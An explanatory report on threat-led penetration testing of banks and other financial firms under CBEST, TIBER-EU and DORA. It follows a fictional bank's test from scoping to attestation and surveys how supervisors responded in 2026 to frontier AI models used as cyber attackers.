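# Threat-led penetration testing in finance and autonomous AI cyber attackers

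## What threat-led testing is and why supervisors use it

In threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), hired specialists try to break into a financial institution's live systems to find out how well it would withstand a real cyber attack. Over several months, they use the methods of criminals or state hackers who might plausibly target the institution, and most of its staff do not know about the test. A public authority, usually a central bank or a financial supervisor, oversees the work. The institutions tested are mainly large banks, along with payment firms, insurers, stock exchanges and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets.

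The *G-7 Fundamental Elements for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2018), a short non-binding guide from seven large economies, describes such a test as "a controlled attempt to compromise the cyber resilience of an entity". The test scenarios come from a threat intelligence report, which sets out research into who would attack this particular institution, why and how. The testers target people and working routines as well as machines.

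The testers who play the attacker form the red team. The institution's own defenders are the blue team, and nobody tells them that a test is under way. A few insiders, the control team, know about the test, manage its risks and can stop it at any point. (The G7 calls this group the white team, and in Britain it is the control group.) At the end, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the institution carried out the test to the required standard. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the handbook for such tests in Europe, explains that nobody passes or fails; the test shows the parties strengths and weaknesses from which the institution should learn.

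Secrecy and the use of live systems set threat-led testing apart. The European Commission notes in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the detailed EU rules on these tests, that staff who know a test is coming are likely to be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. The Commission also warns that testing systems while customers are using them can cause crashes, interrupted services, lost or altered data, and leaks. It therefore limits the tests to institutions where the risk is justified.

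### Flaws, exploits and the instruments that look for them

Many intrusions depend at some point on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration. An exploit is the code or technique that attackers use to take advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the software maker's fix. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recalls in the Bank of England (2025) review of test findings, used an exploit named EternalBlue against a flaw in a Windows component for sharing files across a network. A patch was available, and many organisations that had not installed it suffered severely. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has a patch ready, often because the maker does not yet know about it.

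Other intrusions need no software flaw. The criminal group Scattered Spider, another of the Centre's examples, has talked helpdesk staff into resetting passwords and login tokens. Scanning tools would not find that weakness, because it lies in how staff handle phone calls.

Supervisors and institutions therefore use several instruments, and people often confuse them. The differences lie in what each one puts to the test.

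| Instrument | What takes place | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software checks systems for known flaws | Whether known holes remain open |
| Ordinary penetration test | Testers try to break into a chosen application or network, usually in a separate test environment | Whether technical flaws or bad settings in that system would let an attacker in |
| Threat-led test | A red team covertly attacks live systems, following scenarios drawn from intelligence | Whether the whole institution can prevent, notice and stop a realistic attack |
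| Cyber stress test | Institutions show how they would handle an assumed successful attack; nobody breaks into anything | Whether they could respond and recover |
| Sector exercise | Many institutions and authorities rehearse a common crisis | Whether they can coordinate decisions and communication |

Ordinary and threat-led penetration tests are easy to confuse because both involve hired people breaking into systems. Mroczka and Piekutowski (2026), in *Threat-led penetration testing (TLPT)*, distinguish them from the standpoint of Polish supervision, where Piekutowski works. An ordinary test usually looks for known weaknesses in one system, while a threat-led test also examines how monitoring works, how staff escalate suspicions and how the security team reacts. Afterwards, in purple teaming, the red and blue teams work through the attack together. These additions make threat-led tests costly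 and complicated, so institutions run them far less often than ordinary ones.

Threat-led tests supplement cheaper forms of testing. Under EU law, all but the very smallest financial institutions must run appropriate tests at least once a year on all systems that support a critical or important function. Such a function is a service whose failure would seriously harm the institution, its customers or the financial system. Scans, source code reviews and ordinary penetration tests all count towards this requirement.

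### Why audits were not enough

The case for testing banks' defences by attacking them developed in London. In June 2013 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, recommended that the authorities work with the most important firms to test and improve their resilience to cyber attack. The authorities first sent a questionnaire to thirty-six firms: the largest British and foreign banks active in London, and the main payment systems, clearing houses and exchanges.

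Andrew Gracie (2015), then an executive director at the Bank, explained the reasoning in a speech, *Cyber resilience*. Banks had long prepared for fires, floods and bombs by keeping a second site at a safe distance and copying their data to it. Gracie argued that a cyber attack defeats this arrangement because the two sites run the same systems and mirror each other's data, so an attacker who destroys or corrupts one may do the same to the other. Unlike a flood, an attacker also adapts. Gracie expected attackers to get inside networks whatever the perimeter defences, and concluded that an institution's ability to notice and respond mattered as much as those defences.

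Existing assurance did not measure that ability. Firms were spending heavily on cyber security, but they checked the results largely through audits and samples of their controls, and internal auditors struggled to keep pace with the subject. An audit can establish that an alarm system exists and that somebody is assigned to watch it, but not whether that person would notice a patient intruder. The direct way to find out is to have testers act as one.

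Gracie also said that the Bank worried less about individual cases of fraud, which are a matter for the police and the conduct regulator, than about attacks that could disable a key firm and spread through the system. That is why these tests focus on critical functions and why the authorities began with a short list of firms.

### From voluntary scheme to legal duty

The Bank of England (2014) launched its scheme, CBEST, on 10 June 2014. It combined intelligence from government and commercial providers, and accredited companies carried out the attacks. Participation was voluntary at first, though the Financial Policy Committee soon urged firms to take part as early as practicable. By November 2015, Gracie had told the Bank's governing body that compulsory testing was coming for the bigger firms, according to published minutes reported in *Mandatory cyber-testing just around the corner, says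 Bank* (Hamblin, 2015).

As other authorities took up the idea, a bank active in ten countries risked facing ten incompatible tests. Two documents published in 2018 addressed this risk by aiming for mutual recognition, so that a supervisor in one country could rely on a test that another had overseen. The G7 guide set out six elements that any national scheme should contain: scoping and risk management, resourcing, threat intelligence, the penetration test, closure and remediation, and the sharing of anonymised findings across the sector. The ECB published the original version of TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming) as a voluntary common standard for national authorities in Europe.

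The European Union then made threat-led tests mandatory for selected institutions through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which was adopted in December 2022 and has applied since January 2025. The Commission based its detailed rules on TIBER-EU, and the ECB revised the TIBER-EU handbook to match (*TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). An institution that completes a TIBER-EU test now also fulfils DORA's testing obligation, provided it meets the formal requirements its authority has set.

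This step secured participation but made the framework somewhat less flexible. Central banks can revise a handbook among themselves, but the three-year cycle and the requirement to test live systems are now in an EU regulation, so changing them takes legislation.

### Who has to undergo a test, how often, and at whose hands

The European duty is the most explicit, because the Commission's rules list the types of institution that must take part: banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, central securities depositories (which keep the records of who owns which securities), clearing houses, the leading trading venues and the largest insurers. Payment institutions must also take part if they handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt an institution whose size, importance or technology does not justify a test, and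 can add other institutions where these factors do justify one.

Each institution on the list must undergo a test at least every three years, unless its supervisor asks for a longer or shorter interval. It may use its own staff as the red team if the authority approves, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. At the standard pace, that means at least once every nine years, as Mroczka and Piekutowski point out. Banks that EU law classes as "significant" may use only outside testers, and the ECB is their responsible authority, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The threat intelligence provider must always come from outside the institution.

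Britain achieves a similar result through supervisory requests. Under the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a test takes place when the regulator asks for one as part of its supervisory cycle, when a firm proposes one and the regulator agrees, or when the regulator wants proof after an incident that repairs have worked. Independent companies with CBEST accreditation supply the threat intelligence and carry out the attack. The Bank drew its 2025 findings from thirteen assessments. At that rate, each firm in a group the size of the original thirty-six would be tested about once every three years, close to the European interval.

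A lighter version exists for firms whose failure would not destabilise the financial system. Under the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024), a firm manages the test itself, again with accredited outside providers, and reports a summary to the regulator. A firm can start a test on its own initiative, and the test may count as a supervisory assessment if the firm tells the regulator beforehand, gives the regulator a say in the scope and shares the resulting remediation plan.

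The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has banks rate their own inherent exposure as low, medium or high, and expects those rated medium or high to run its version of the test, called iCAST, "within a reasonable time", according to a circular that RegAlert reproduces. CREST, the British body that accredits testers, describes the same rule in *iCAST* in terms of cyber maturity, saying that banks aiming for an intermediate or advanced level must do the test. The HKMA's *Supervisory Approach on Cyber Risk Management* (2024) has since put its general supervision of banks' cyber risk into a statutory guideline.

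Singapore relies on guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2021 guidelines state that institutions should carry out an "adversarial attack simulation exercise" against the people, processes and technology behind their critical services, according to Kroll's *Demystifying the MAS' 2021 Technology Risk Management Guidelines*. The guidelines also cover payment firms, brokers and insurers, but as a framework of best practice, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The Association of Banks in Singapore, the banks' trade body, provides a manual called *Red Team* (2024). Australia has a scheme closer to the British one. Its Council of Financial Regulators, which includes the central bank and the supervisors, introduced an intelligence-led framework called CORIE in 2020.

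The United States is the exception among the large financial centres because no federal supervisor both requires a bank to let a red team attack its live systems and oversees the result. American regulators encourage tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through a crisis, and focus their examinations on governance and outside suppliers. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* compares the United States with Britain and finds no American equivalent of the British attacks on live systems, although the United States belongs to the G7 and shares in its guide. American banks can still hire red teams voluntarily, and the European subsidiary of an American group falls under DORA if it meets the criteria.

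### What changed in 2026

Supervisors were already considering AI before 2026, mostly as an aid to human attackers. The Bank of England's 2025 review lists AI-driven automation among the techniques of the most capable groups, and in it the National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI has made phishing easier. During 2026, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, proved able to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. They do so as AI agents, programs in which a model pursues a goal by itself, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next step. Some capable models are also open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's safeguards. An attacker who leaves most of an intrusion to such an agent, here called an AI attacker, may work faster and more cheaply than the human groups on which testers have modelled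 their scenarios. Its abilities may also change a good deal between tests if they are three years apart.

There are four views on what to do. The first is to keep the current tests but act faster, especially in fixing the weaknesses they find. The second, more radical, is to redesign the tests around AI attackers and put AI agents on the red team. The third is that if many banks depend on the same few technology suppliers, the authorities should test those suppliers and the sector as a whole, not just individual institutions. The fourth is to use threat-led testing in finance as a model for evaluating AI systems themselves.

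Much of the disagreement is about facts. The urgency of any redesign depends on how well AI agents can attack actively defended networks, which is harder than finding flaws in code. Its feasibility depends on whether such agents can work on live banking systems without causing the damage the tests are meant to prevent. All four views also assume to some degree that threat-led tests make institutions safer, which twelve years of practice do not by themselves establish.

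## How a threat-led test runs from scoping to attestation

Four texts govern a test of a large European bank. Article 26 of DORA, reproduced with its explanatory recitals in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), creates the duty to test. The European Commission's regulation of 2025 sets the stages, documents and deadlines, and the ECB's TIBER-EU handbook explains how to carry out each stage. *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), also from the ECB, adds arrangements for the significant banks the ECB supervises directly. Only DORA and the Commission's regulation are binding, and they prevail where the ECB's texts differ.

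Lindhafen Bank is a fictional mid-sized lender in a euro area country. Its national authorities have designated it as systemically important in that country, and the ECB classes it as significant. Its critical functions include instant payments, which are euro transfers that arrive within seconds at any hour. The table follows Lindhafen's test through its stages and gives the time limit for each step. Limits marked "binding" come from the Commission's regulation, and those marked "guidance" come from the handbook.

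| Step | Time limit | Status | Lindhafen's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority notifies the bank | None | | 4 January 2027 |
| Bank submits its initiation documents | 3 months after notification | Binding | 15 March (limit 4 April) |
| Bank submits its scope document | 6 months after notification | Binding | 7 June (limit 4 July); approved 21 June |
| Threat intelligence report | 4 to 6 weeks | Guidance | Approved 26 July |
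| Red team test plan | 2 to 3 weeks | Guidance | Approved 16 August |
| Active attack | At least 12 weeks | Binding | 16 August to 15 November |
| Red team report | 4 weeks after the attack ends | Binding | 13 December |
| Blue team report, replay and purple teaming | 10 weeks after the attack ends | Binding | 7 to 20 January 2028 (limit 24 January) |
| Summary of findings and remediation plan | 8 weeks after the authority accepts both reports | Binding | 27 March |
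| Attestation | None | | 24 April |

The regulation sets deadlines for the bank and the testers, but it sets none for the authority leading the test to approve the scope, the intelligence report or the test plan, check the final reports, or issue the attestation. A bank that used all its allotted time, with an attack of the minimum length, would need about 65 weeks, not counting the authority's reading time. Lindhafen's test takes nearly sixteen months.

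### Selection and the control team

The authority applies the European Commission's criteria when it decides whether to exempt a bank from testing or to add one. It considers how easily others could replace the bank's services, how closely the bank is connected to the rest of the sector, how complex its technology is and how well it already monitors its systems. The ECB keeps its own list of significant banks that must take part and updates it every year. National authorities deal with the other institutions. For example, the scheme in *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025), from Malta's financial supervisor, the MFSA, leaves significant banks to the ECB.

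A significant bank may run extra TIBER-EU tests voluntarily, but the ECB does not count them towards the legal duty, and they do not postpone the next compulsory test.

Lindhafen's test starts when the ECB's letter reaches a contact person the bank named in advance. The ECB assigns the test either to its own team or to a national one, and appoints a test manager and at least one alternate. The test manager approves the main documents and checks that the bank follows the rules, but does not run the test. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to choose test managers who are not also supervising the bank, partly to protect secrecy and partly because the test is meant as a learning exercise.

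The bank is responsible for running the test. Lindhafen appoints its head of operational risk as control team lead. By 15 March the lead has sent the test manager a project plan, contact details, the secure channels everyone will use, a statement that the testers will be external, and a code name, Heron. From then on, participants avoid writing the bank's name in documents about the test.

Once the test manager has accepted these documents, the lead assembles the control team. The Commission wants the team to be as small as possible, yet senior enough to reach the board and knowledgeable enough to judge risks. Lindhafen's team has five members: the lead, the chief information security officer, a payments manager, a lawyer and one employee of the company that hosts the payment software. The security officer is included because serious alarms at the bank reach that person, so the control team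 will hear at once if the defenders notice the red team.

### Choosing what to attack

DORA requires each test to cover "several or all" of an institution's critical or important functions, on the live systems that support them. Instant payments alone would not be enough, so Lindhafen adds customers' online access to their current accounts. According to a recital in Springlex's edition, the bank may choose which functions to include and how many, but the authority must validate its choice.

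The scope document has to list every critical function and explain why the bank left any out of the test. For each function in scope, it names the supporting systems, the countries where the bank uses them and any outside company that runs them. The ECB suggests a maximum of ten functions. When choosing them, the bank considers its own business and the damage a failure would cause elsewhere in the sector. The Commission adds that a function may matter for its symbolic or political status. Lindhafen's board approves the document before it goes to the test manager.

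The document also sets provisional flags, the objectives that the red team will try to reach. Each flag concerns the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability of a system. Lindhafen sets three for instant payments:

- **Integrity:** change the recipient of a one-cent payment between two accounts that the control team has opened for the purpose.
- **Availability:** obtain administrator rights sufficient to shut down the payment gateway, the server through which all instant payments pass, and then stop.
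- **Confidentiality:** copy a file of invented payment records out of the bank.

All three let the red team prove that it could cause serious harm without causing it. The red team's route to its targets is much less restricted than the targets themselves. According to the ECB's handbook, the red team may use the bank's entire technical infrastructure as a way in, so it could reach payment systems by first breaking into a poorly protected system unrelated to payments.

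Some of that infrastructure belongs to suppliers. If a supplier's systems are in scope, the bank must secure the supplier's participation and remains responsible for compliance, so the ECB recommends that contracts with suppliers permit such tests. DORA also provides for pooled tests, in which several banks test a common supplier together. For subsidiaries, Austria's supervisor decides case by case, but expects little benefit from including a small one in the same country that shares its parent's technology, according to FMA's *DORA*. If a bank operates across borders, authorities in the other countries concerned have 20 working days to ask to observe the test or to assign their own test manager.

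Britain's CBEST defines the target of the attack slightly differently, as a firm's "important business services" (Bank of England, *CBEST Implementation Guide*). An instant-payments service would probably qualify as a target under either system.

### Who may carry out the attack

Before the testing phase begins, Lindhafen must hire a threat intelligence provider and a red team. Article 27 of DORA, which Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27* reproduces, requires testers "of the highest suitability and reputability" with specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red team testing. They must be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or adhere to a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They must also provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of a test.

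The European Commission has set minimum requirements for experience and references. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and their company must provide at least five references. The intelligence provider needs a manager with five years' experience and another member with two years, as well as three earlier assignments and three references. Both must carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

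One company may supply both the threat intelligence and the red team, but it must keep the two groups of staff separate to avoid conflicts of interest. For the same reason, the intelligence staff may not do defensive work for the bank at the same time, and the red team may not work for an intelligence company that does. The control team documents its checks and shows them to the test manager, who can block a contract. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire a provider that doesn't meet the criteria on experience, references or insurance, if the bank records the measures it has taken to offset the additional risk.

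Lindhafen is a significant bank, so it must hire external testers. Other institutions may use an internal red team, which must consist of a lead and at least two others who have all worked for the institution or its group's technology company for the previous twelve months. The institution must show that taking them away from their normal work will not weaken its defences. Every third test must be external, and adding one outside consultant does not satisfy this rule because a mixed team counts as internal. The ECB is wary of internal testers because they already know what the institution can detect, which a real intruder would have to find out. It recommends adding at least an experienced external manager to the team.

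The Bank of England notes that one designated body, CREST, handles accreditation and certification under CBEST. The European rules name no single accreditor and leave more of the checking to each bank and its test manager. They also measure competence by years of experience and past assignments, so it is unclear how an AI agent on the red team would qualify.

### From intelligence to scenarios

Lindhafen's provider starts work on 21 June, when the authority approves the scope. The provider looks for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that customers could mistake for the bank's, software visible from the internet, and posts in which employees reveal which systems they use. It also researches the people who might attack the bank, including their motives and usual methods.

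The provider has a few weeks for such preparation and must obey the law, unlike real attackers, who may spend months on it. To help, the ECB expects the bank to supply a technical overview of the systems in scope and examples of recent attacks against it. The authority may also provide a general survey of threats to the country's financial sector as a starting point. These surveys are optional, but the handbook recommends them and suggests updating them as new attackers and methods emerge. An updated survey could bring a new kind of threat into many tests at once.

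The provider then proposes a range of scenarios, and the control team lead selects at least three after hearing from the provider, the test manager and the testers. The intelligence report must include at least one scenario threatening availability, one threatening the integrity of data and one threatening confidentiality. Lindhafen selects scenarios in which a criminal gang deceives the helpdesk to divert payments, a state-backed group enters through the hosting company's maintenance connection to disrupt payments, and an extortion gang steals payment records.

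At most one of the selected scenarios may depart from the evidence about existing attackers. The European Commission allows this scenario to be based on a forward-looking and even fictional threat, and the ECB calls it scenario-X. Lindhafen adds a scenario-X as its fourth scenario, in which an attacker's AI agent studies a newly published patch, works out which flaw it fixes and builds an exploit within hours, before the bank has installed the patch. Human testers will imitate this attacker.

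The limit matters to the dispute over AI because a provider that merely expects AI attackers can put them only in the scenario-X. If it can document real ones, it may put them in any scenario, since the ordinary rules require only that a threat be relevant and realistic. The scenarios can still change during the attack, because the intelligence provider remains available and can supply new material. The control team lead and the test manager must approve any resulting change to the plan. If they and the red team agree, the ECB's handbook also allows one ordinary scenario to become a scenario-X during the attack, provided the test does not already have one.

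At this point CBEST also includes a Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment, which examines the firm's own threat intelligence work. Finadium's *UK regulators report weakness in cyber threat intelligence operations* describes this assessment as a source of the regulators' annual findings. The European procedure encourages the provider to cooperate with the bank's intelligence staff but has no such assessment.

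The red team turns the scenarios into a test plan. For each scenario, the plan sets out the attacker's goals, the expected route, the flags and a timetable for getting into the network, moving through it and getting out. It also lists forbidden techniques, ethical limits on deceiving staff, and the help the control team may have to give. The control team and the authority approve the plan before the attack starts.

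### Twelve weeks or more on live systems

The active phase must last at least twelve weeks. The Commission based this minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, so that testers have time to go through every stage of an attack. Lindhafen plans thirteen because it has four scenarios. The red team reports to the control team and the test manager at least once a week, and the ECB recommends daily contact during critical periods.

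A test may not go as planned. In the first scenario, a tester phones the helpdesk, poses as a travelling employee and asks for a new login token. The helpdesk calls back on the number in the staff directory, reaches the real employee and refuses. The red team then tries emails with a false login page, which also fail. By 13 September, the planned date for reaching the internal network, the team is still outside it.

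The control team can now provide a leg-up, which is access or information that lets a stuck red team continue. Here the team gives the testers a login for a fictional contractor, with the same rights as any new arrival. The control team and the test manager must both approve any help not already in the plan. According to the handbook, a leg-up should never give the testers a flag directly or switch off a security control, and each one must be recorded.

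Leg-ups make the result harder to summarise but more informative. Without one, the first scenario would have shown only that Lindhafen's helpdesk followed its procedure. The leg-up also lets the bank learn what would happen if another attacker, or the same one after six more months of trying, did get in. The red team's report must list every leg-up so that readers can tell which results depended on help.

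Inside the network, the red team finds a password that an administrator left in a script on a shared drive. On Thursday 30 September, the team uses it to log in to a server that controls the payment gateway. An analyst in the bank's security centre sees the login, finds the hour suspicious and asks the chief information security officer for permission to disconnect the gateway. Disconnecting it would stop the intruder but also halt every customer's instant payments.

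The security officer alerts the control team lead, who tells the red team to stop and informs the test manager. The analyst, who still believes the attack is real, receives permission to block the stolen account but not to disconnect the gateway. The control team must also prevent steps that would be normal in a real incident, such as a call to the police. The control team then proposes a way to continue without revealing the test, and the test manager has to validate the proposal. Lindhafen pauses the test until Monday and resumes with the second scenario, in which the red team uses a different way in. Three weeks later, the red team returns to the first scenario and changes the recipient of the one-cent payment.

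If no such solution exists, the red and blue teams may, as a last resort and with the authority's prior approval, continue together in a limited form of purple teaming. They might agree that the testers carry on after each detection, which the European Commission calls "catch-and-release", or play through the decisions managers would face. This time counts towards the twelve weeks. The regulation has no equivalent rule on suspensions, which gives a cautious bank another reason to plan more than the minimum.

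### Controlling damage and stopping the test

The rules anticipate accidents like the near-disconnection at Lindhafen. The control team's risk assessment must cover harm from the blue team's response as well as from the attack itself. It must also consider leaks of sensitive information, needless escalation of the incident, incomplete repair of systems afterwards, and effects on other institutions or on financial stability. The control team carries out the assessment before the testing phase, consults the test manager about it and reviews it as the test proceeds. The ECB tells banks to check beforehand that they can restore every system in scope from a backup.

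The testers may not destroy equipment or alter data in an uncontrolled way without authorisation, deliberately interrupt a critical function, attack systems outside the agreed scope or disclose the results. The ECB adds that contracts should rule out blackmail, threats and bribery, all of which a real gang might use. The Commission's safeguards also include "scope and date kill switches", which disable the testers' tools outside the agreed systems or after an agreed date. At the end of the test, the testers remove their malware and hidden access points, shut down the servers from which they controlled the attack and delete the passwords they captured.

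The texts differ on who may halt a test. Under the Commission's regulation, the control team lead may suspend it in exceptional circumstances that put data, assets or critical functions at risk, whether at the bank, a supplier or elsewhere in the sector. The handbook lets the control team halt the test temporarily or completely at any time if there are concerns about damage. The ECB's guide for significant banks says the control team may order a pause "in agreement with" the test manager.

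A literal reading of the guide would require Lindhafen to get a second person's consent while its payment gateway was failing. The regulation takes precedence and does not require prior consent for a suspension, so the lead can suspend the test first and telephone afterwards. This difference could matter a great deal with software that takes many steps in a minute, though it may rarely matter with human testers, who move slowly and report often.

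If the bank breaks the rules, the ECB's main power is to end the test, require the bank to repeat it or refuse the attestation. This takes time, because the test manager first warns the control team lead and gives the bank a chance to correct the problem, and the ECB acts only if that fails. DORA excludes the authorities from the group that operates the risk controls and leaves the institution fully responsible for the effects of the test, even after it has received an attestation.

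### What each party knows

The blue team is not told about the test, both to keep its reactions realistic and because defenders who expect testers might mistake a real intruder for one. The control team may tell a member of the blue team only for a compelling reason and with the test manager's agreement. If secrecy fails altogether, the bank may lose its attestation.

| Date | Board and control team | Test manager | Intelligence provider and red team | Blue team |
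|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The board and one contact person know that a test is coming; there is no control team yet | Knows the bank and the start date | Not yet hired | Knows nothing |
| 21 June | Know the functions in scope and the provisional flags | Has approved the scope | Know the scope and receive an overview of the systems | Knows nothing |
| 16 August | The control team knows the scenarios, the timetable and the possible leg-ups; the board receives progress reports | Has approved the full plan | Know the plan but not how well the bank can detect them | Knows nothing |
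| 30 September | The control team knows that the alarm came from the test | Learns of the alarm and the suspension | The red team knows that it must stop | Sees an intruder and believes the attack is real |
| 15 November | Know which flags the red team reached | Knows the same from weekly meetings | Know their own actions, but only part of what the defenders saw | Learns that a test took place |
| 13 December | Receive the red team's report | Receives the report | Have delivered their account of the attack | Reads, step by step, what happened |

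The control team has the most uncomfortable role in this arrangement, because its members must mislead colleagues for months. The security officer told the analyst that the request was turned down because customers would lose access to their payments, which was true but not the whole reason.

### Reports, replay and purple teaming

The active phase ends when the control team, the test manager, the red team and the intelligence provider agree to end it. The control team lead then tells the blue team about the test. Within four weeks, the red team delivers its report, which covers the flags it reached and missed, the methods that worked and failed, the leg-ups it received, and the weaknesses it found and their root causes.

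The blue team responds with its own report, stating what it detected at each step of the attack and attaching the matching log entries. Comparing the two reports can reveal failures that neither side would find alone. At Lindhafen, the monitoring software logged the theft of the administrator's password on 22 September, but nobody had set up an alert for that kind of event, and the analyst noticed nothing for another eight days.

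In practice, the blue team has to finish its report well before the formal deadline, which is ten weeks after the attack ends. The two teams must also complete the replay and the purple teaming within those ten weeks. The European Commission wants everyone to have both teams' reports before the replay, and the ECB wants the test manager to have checked them by then. Lindhafen's blue team delivers its report on 7 January.

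In the replay, on 18 January, the teams go through the attack in order. The red team explains each action, and the blue team says what it saw and did. Purple teaming follows two days later and covers what might have happened. The control team must hold this exercise on topics that both teams choose, including weaknesses they found and things they could not test. Lindhafen's teams pick two. They rehearse how the bank would have kept payments running if it had disconnected the gateway, and they work through the fourth scenario, which they could not test because no suitable patch appeared during the thirteen weeks.

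Afterwards, the bank's teams and both providers give one another feedback on how the test went. Test managers can choose to join in. The ECB can use anonymised comments to improve the handbook, and each country's test team should look for common weaknesses across all its tests and share them with the sector.

### The remediation plan and the attestation

The test manager asks Lindhafen's blue team for some missing log entries and confirms on 31 January that both reports are complete. From that date, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a remediation plan. For every finding, the plan describes the shortcoming and its root cause, the proposed repair, its priority and expected completion date, the people responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. The root cause matters most for the stolen password. Deleting it from one script would be quick, but Lindhafen has to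 find out why administrators store passwords in scripts and how many others have done so.

The eight weeks apply only to the plan, and the European Commission sets no deadline for completing repairs. It asks the bank to state when it expects to finish, and the bank's usual supervisors follow up. A bank can therefore hold an attestation while serious weaknesses remain open. However, if the red team finds a flaw that puts the bank in immediate danger, the ECB says the control team should arrange a repair during the test while revealing as little as possible about the source.

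The attestation, which Lindhafen receives on 24 April 2028, is mostly a record of procedure. It gives the dates of the test, the functions in scope, any of these that the red team did not test, the suppliers that took part, the length of the active phase, whether the bank used internal testers, and the documents that the authority examined. The Commission's list of required contents does not include whether the red team reached its flags. The list also refers to Article 5(3), a paragraph that does not exist in the published regulation. The corresponding entry in the ECB's handbook suggests that the drafters meant a note on whether the providers met the required standards.

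These contents suit the attestation's main purpose, mutual recognition between authorities. An authority that wants to know how the bank performed needs the summary and the remediation plan. Observers from other countries receive both, and Lindhafen's supervisors also see them. In its handbook, the ECB asks supervisors to treat each test as a snapshot and a means of self-improvement, while its guide for significant banks also calls the test a supervisory tool. The British authorities put more weight on the test's supervisory role. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) describes CBEST as a "regulatory assessment tool".

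## The case for keeping the present tests and acting faster

Most financial supervisors responded to the new AI models in 2026 by telling firms to do what the rules already required, but sooner and more thoroughly. Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026) surveyed these responses in eleven jurisdictions, counting the EU separately from Germany and Spain, for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. *When machines attack* found that most authorities were building on existing cyber risk rules instead of writing separate ones for AI. It concluded that frontier AI leaves the foundations of cyber resilience in place, but that firms must apply them with greater "speed and intensity".

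For supervisors, the foundations of security are familiar: installing patches, limiting who can reach which system, dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and writing secure software. They now want firms to do this work continuously, whereas many used to follow a fixed schedule. They also expect more attacks to succeed, so they want boards to decide faster in a crisis and firms to restore services sooner.

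### What supervisors asked of firms

The ECB made the most specific request. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Claudia Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told the chief executives of significant banks on 7 July that DORA's requirements "remain highly relevant and valid". She gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. The urgent tasks were to patch faster and in larger volumes, improve monitoring, and check that suppliers could keep up. Banks were to start with internet-facing systems. Over the longer term, they should improve recovery and replace technology that its makers no longer support. Buch also told them to fix without delay the weaknesses the ECB had found in earlier inspections and its 2024 cyber stress test.

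The ECB freed some time for this work by moving the deadline for its annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider adjusting inspections and less urgent repairs case by case. Otherwise, the same security staff would have had to do these tasks alongside it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, had made a similar appeal with the Bank of England and the Treasury on 15 May. The three authorities judged that frontier AI models could already do more in cyber security than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They asked firms to find, rank and repair vulnerabilities more quickly, to prepare for many flaws in suppliers' software, and to consider automated defences. They added in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

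The FCA then asked firms how they were coping and published the answers on 2 September, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Firms said AI was helping them find vulnerabilities faster than they could deal with them. Experts often discarded a large share of the AI's findings, but the genuine ones still strained the people who confirm flaws, write fixes and approve changes. The FCA again set no new rules. The law firm Linklaters nevertheless reads the British and European documents as a preview of the questions supervisors will ask, so firms would be unwise to ignore them.

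Germany's supervisor, BaFin, is speeding up its own work too. In May, its president, Mark Branson, announced a new division for short "IT spotlight" inspections. He said in The Star's *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (2026) that these take far less time than full reviews, so BaFin can carry out more of them and respond to recent incidents. At a webinar in June, which the organisers summarised in Bank-Verlag's *Managing Cyber Risks in the Era of Powerful AI Models* (2026), BaFin called full implementation of DORA a solid foundation but said that firms had to do more. In particular, they must be able to assess and repair many new flaws at short notice, and they need a strategy for old systems that can no longer be patched.

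The US Federal Reserve put more weight on flexibility. Crisanto and colleagues report that Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, wanted banks to be free to adopt AI in ways that suit their governance and business models. By October, the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI or deployed AI agents in their defences, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, also cite sources who said some jurisdictions might need more formal guidance. The preference for existing rules may therefore not last everywhere.

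### What they said about testing

None of these authorities proposed a change to threat-led tests, and hardly any mentioned them.

| Source | Position on testing |
|---|---|
| Crisanto and colleagues | Include "realistic testing" among the priorities, without naming threat-led tests |
| Buch | Wants regular tests of recovery arrangements, and exercises on very fast attacks, zero-days, ransomware and supplier failures |
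| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Request no tests; refer firms to effective practices from October 2025 |
| FCA | Treats the testing of patches as a possible bottleneck; lists the 2025 CBEST findings as further reading |
| Bank-Verlag | Counts penetration testing as basic cyber hygiene; wants crisis exercises to include frontier AI |

Hong Kong comes closest to an exception. The HKMA is developing a new testing framework with the industry, according to Crisanto and colleagues, but the framework is meant to improve how banks respond and recover.

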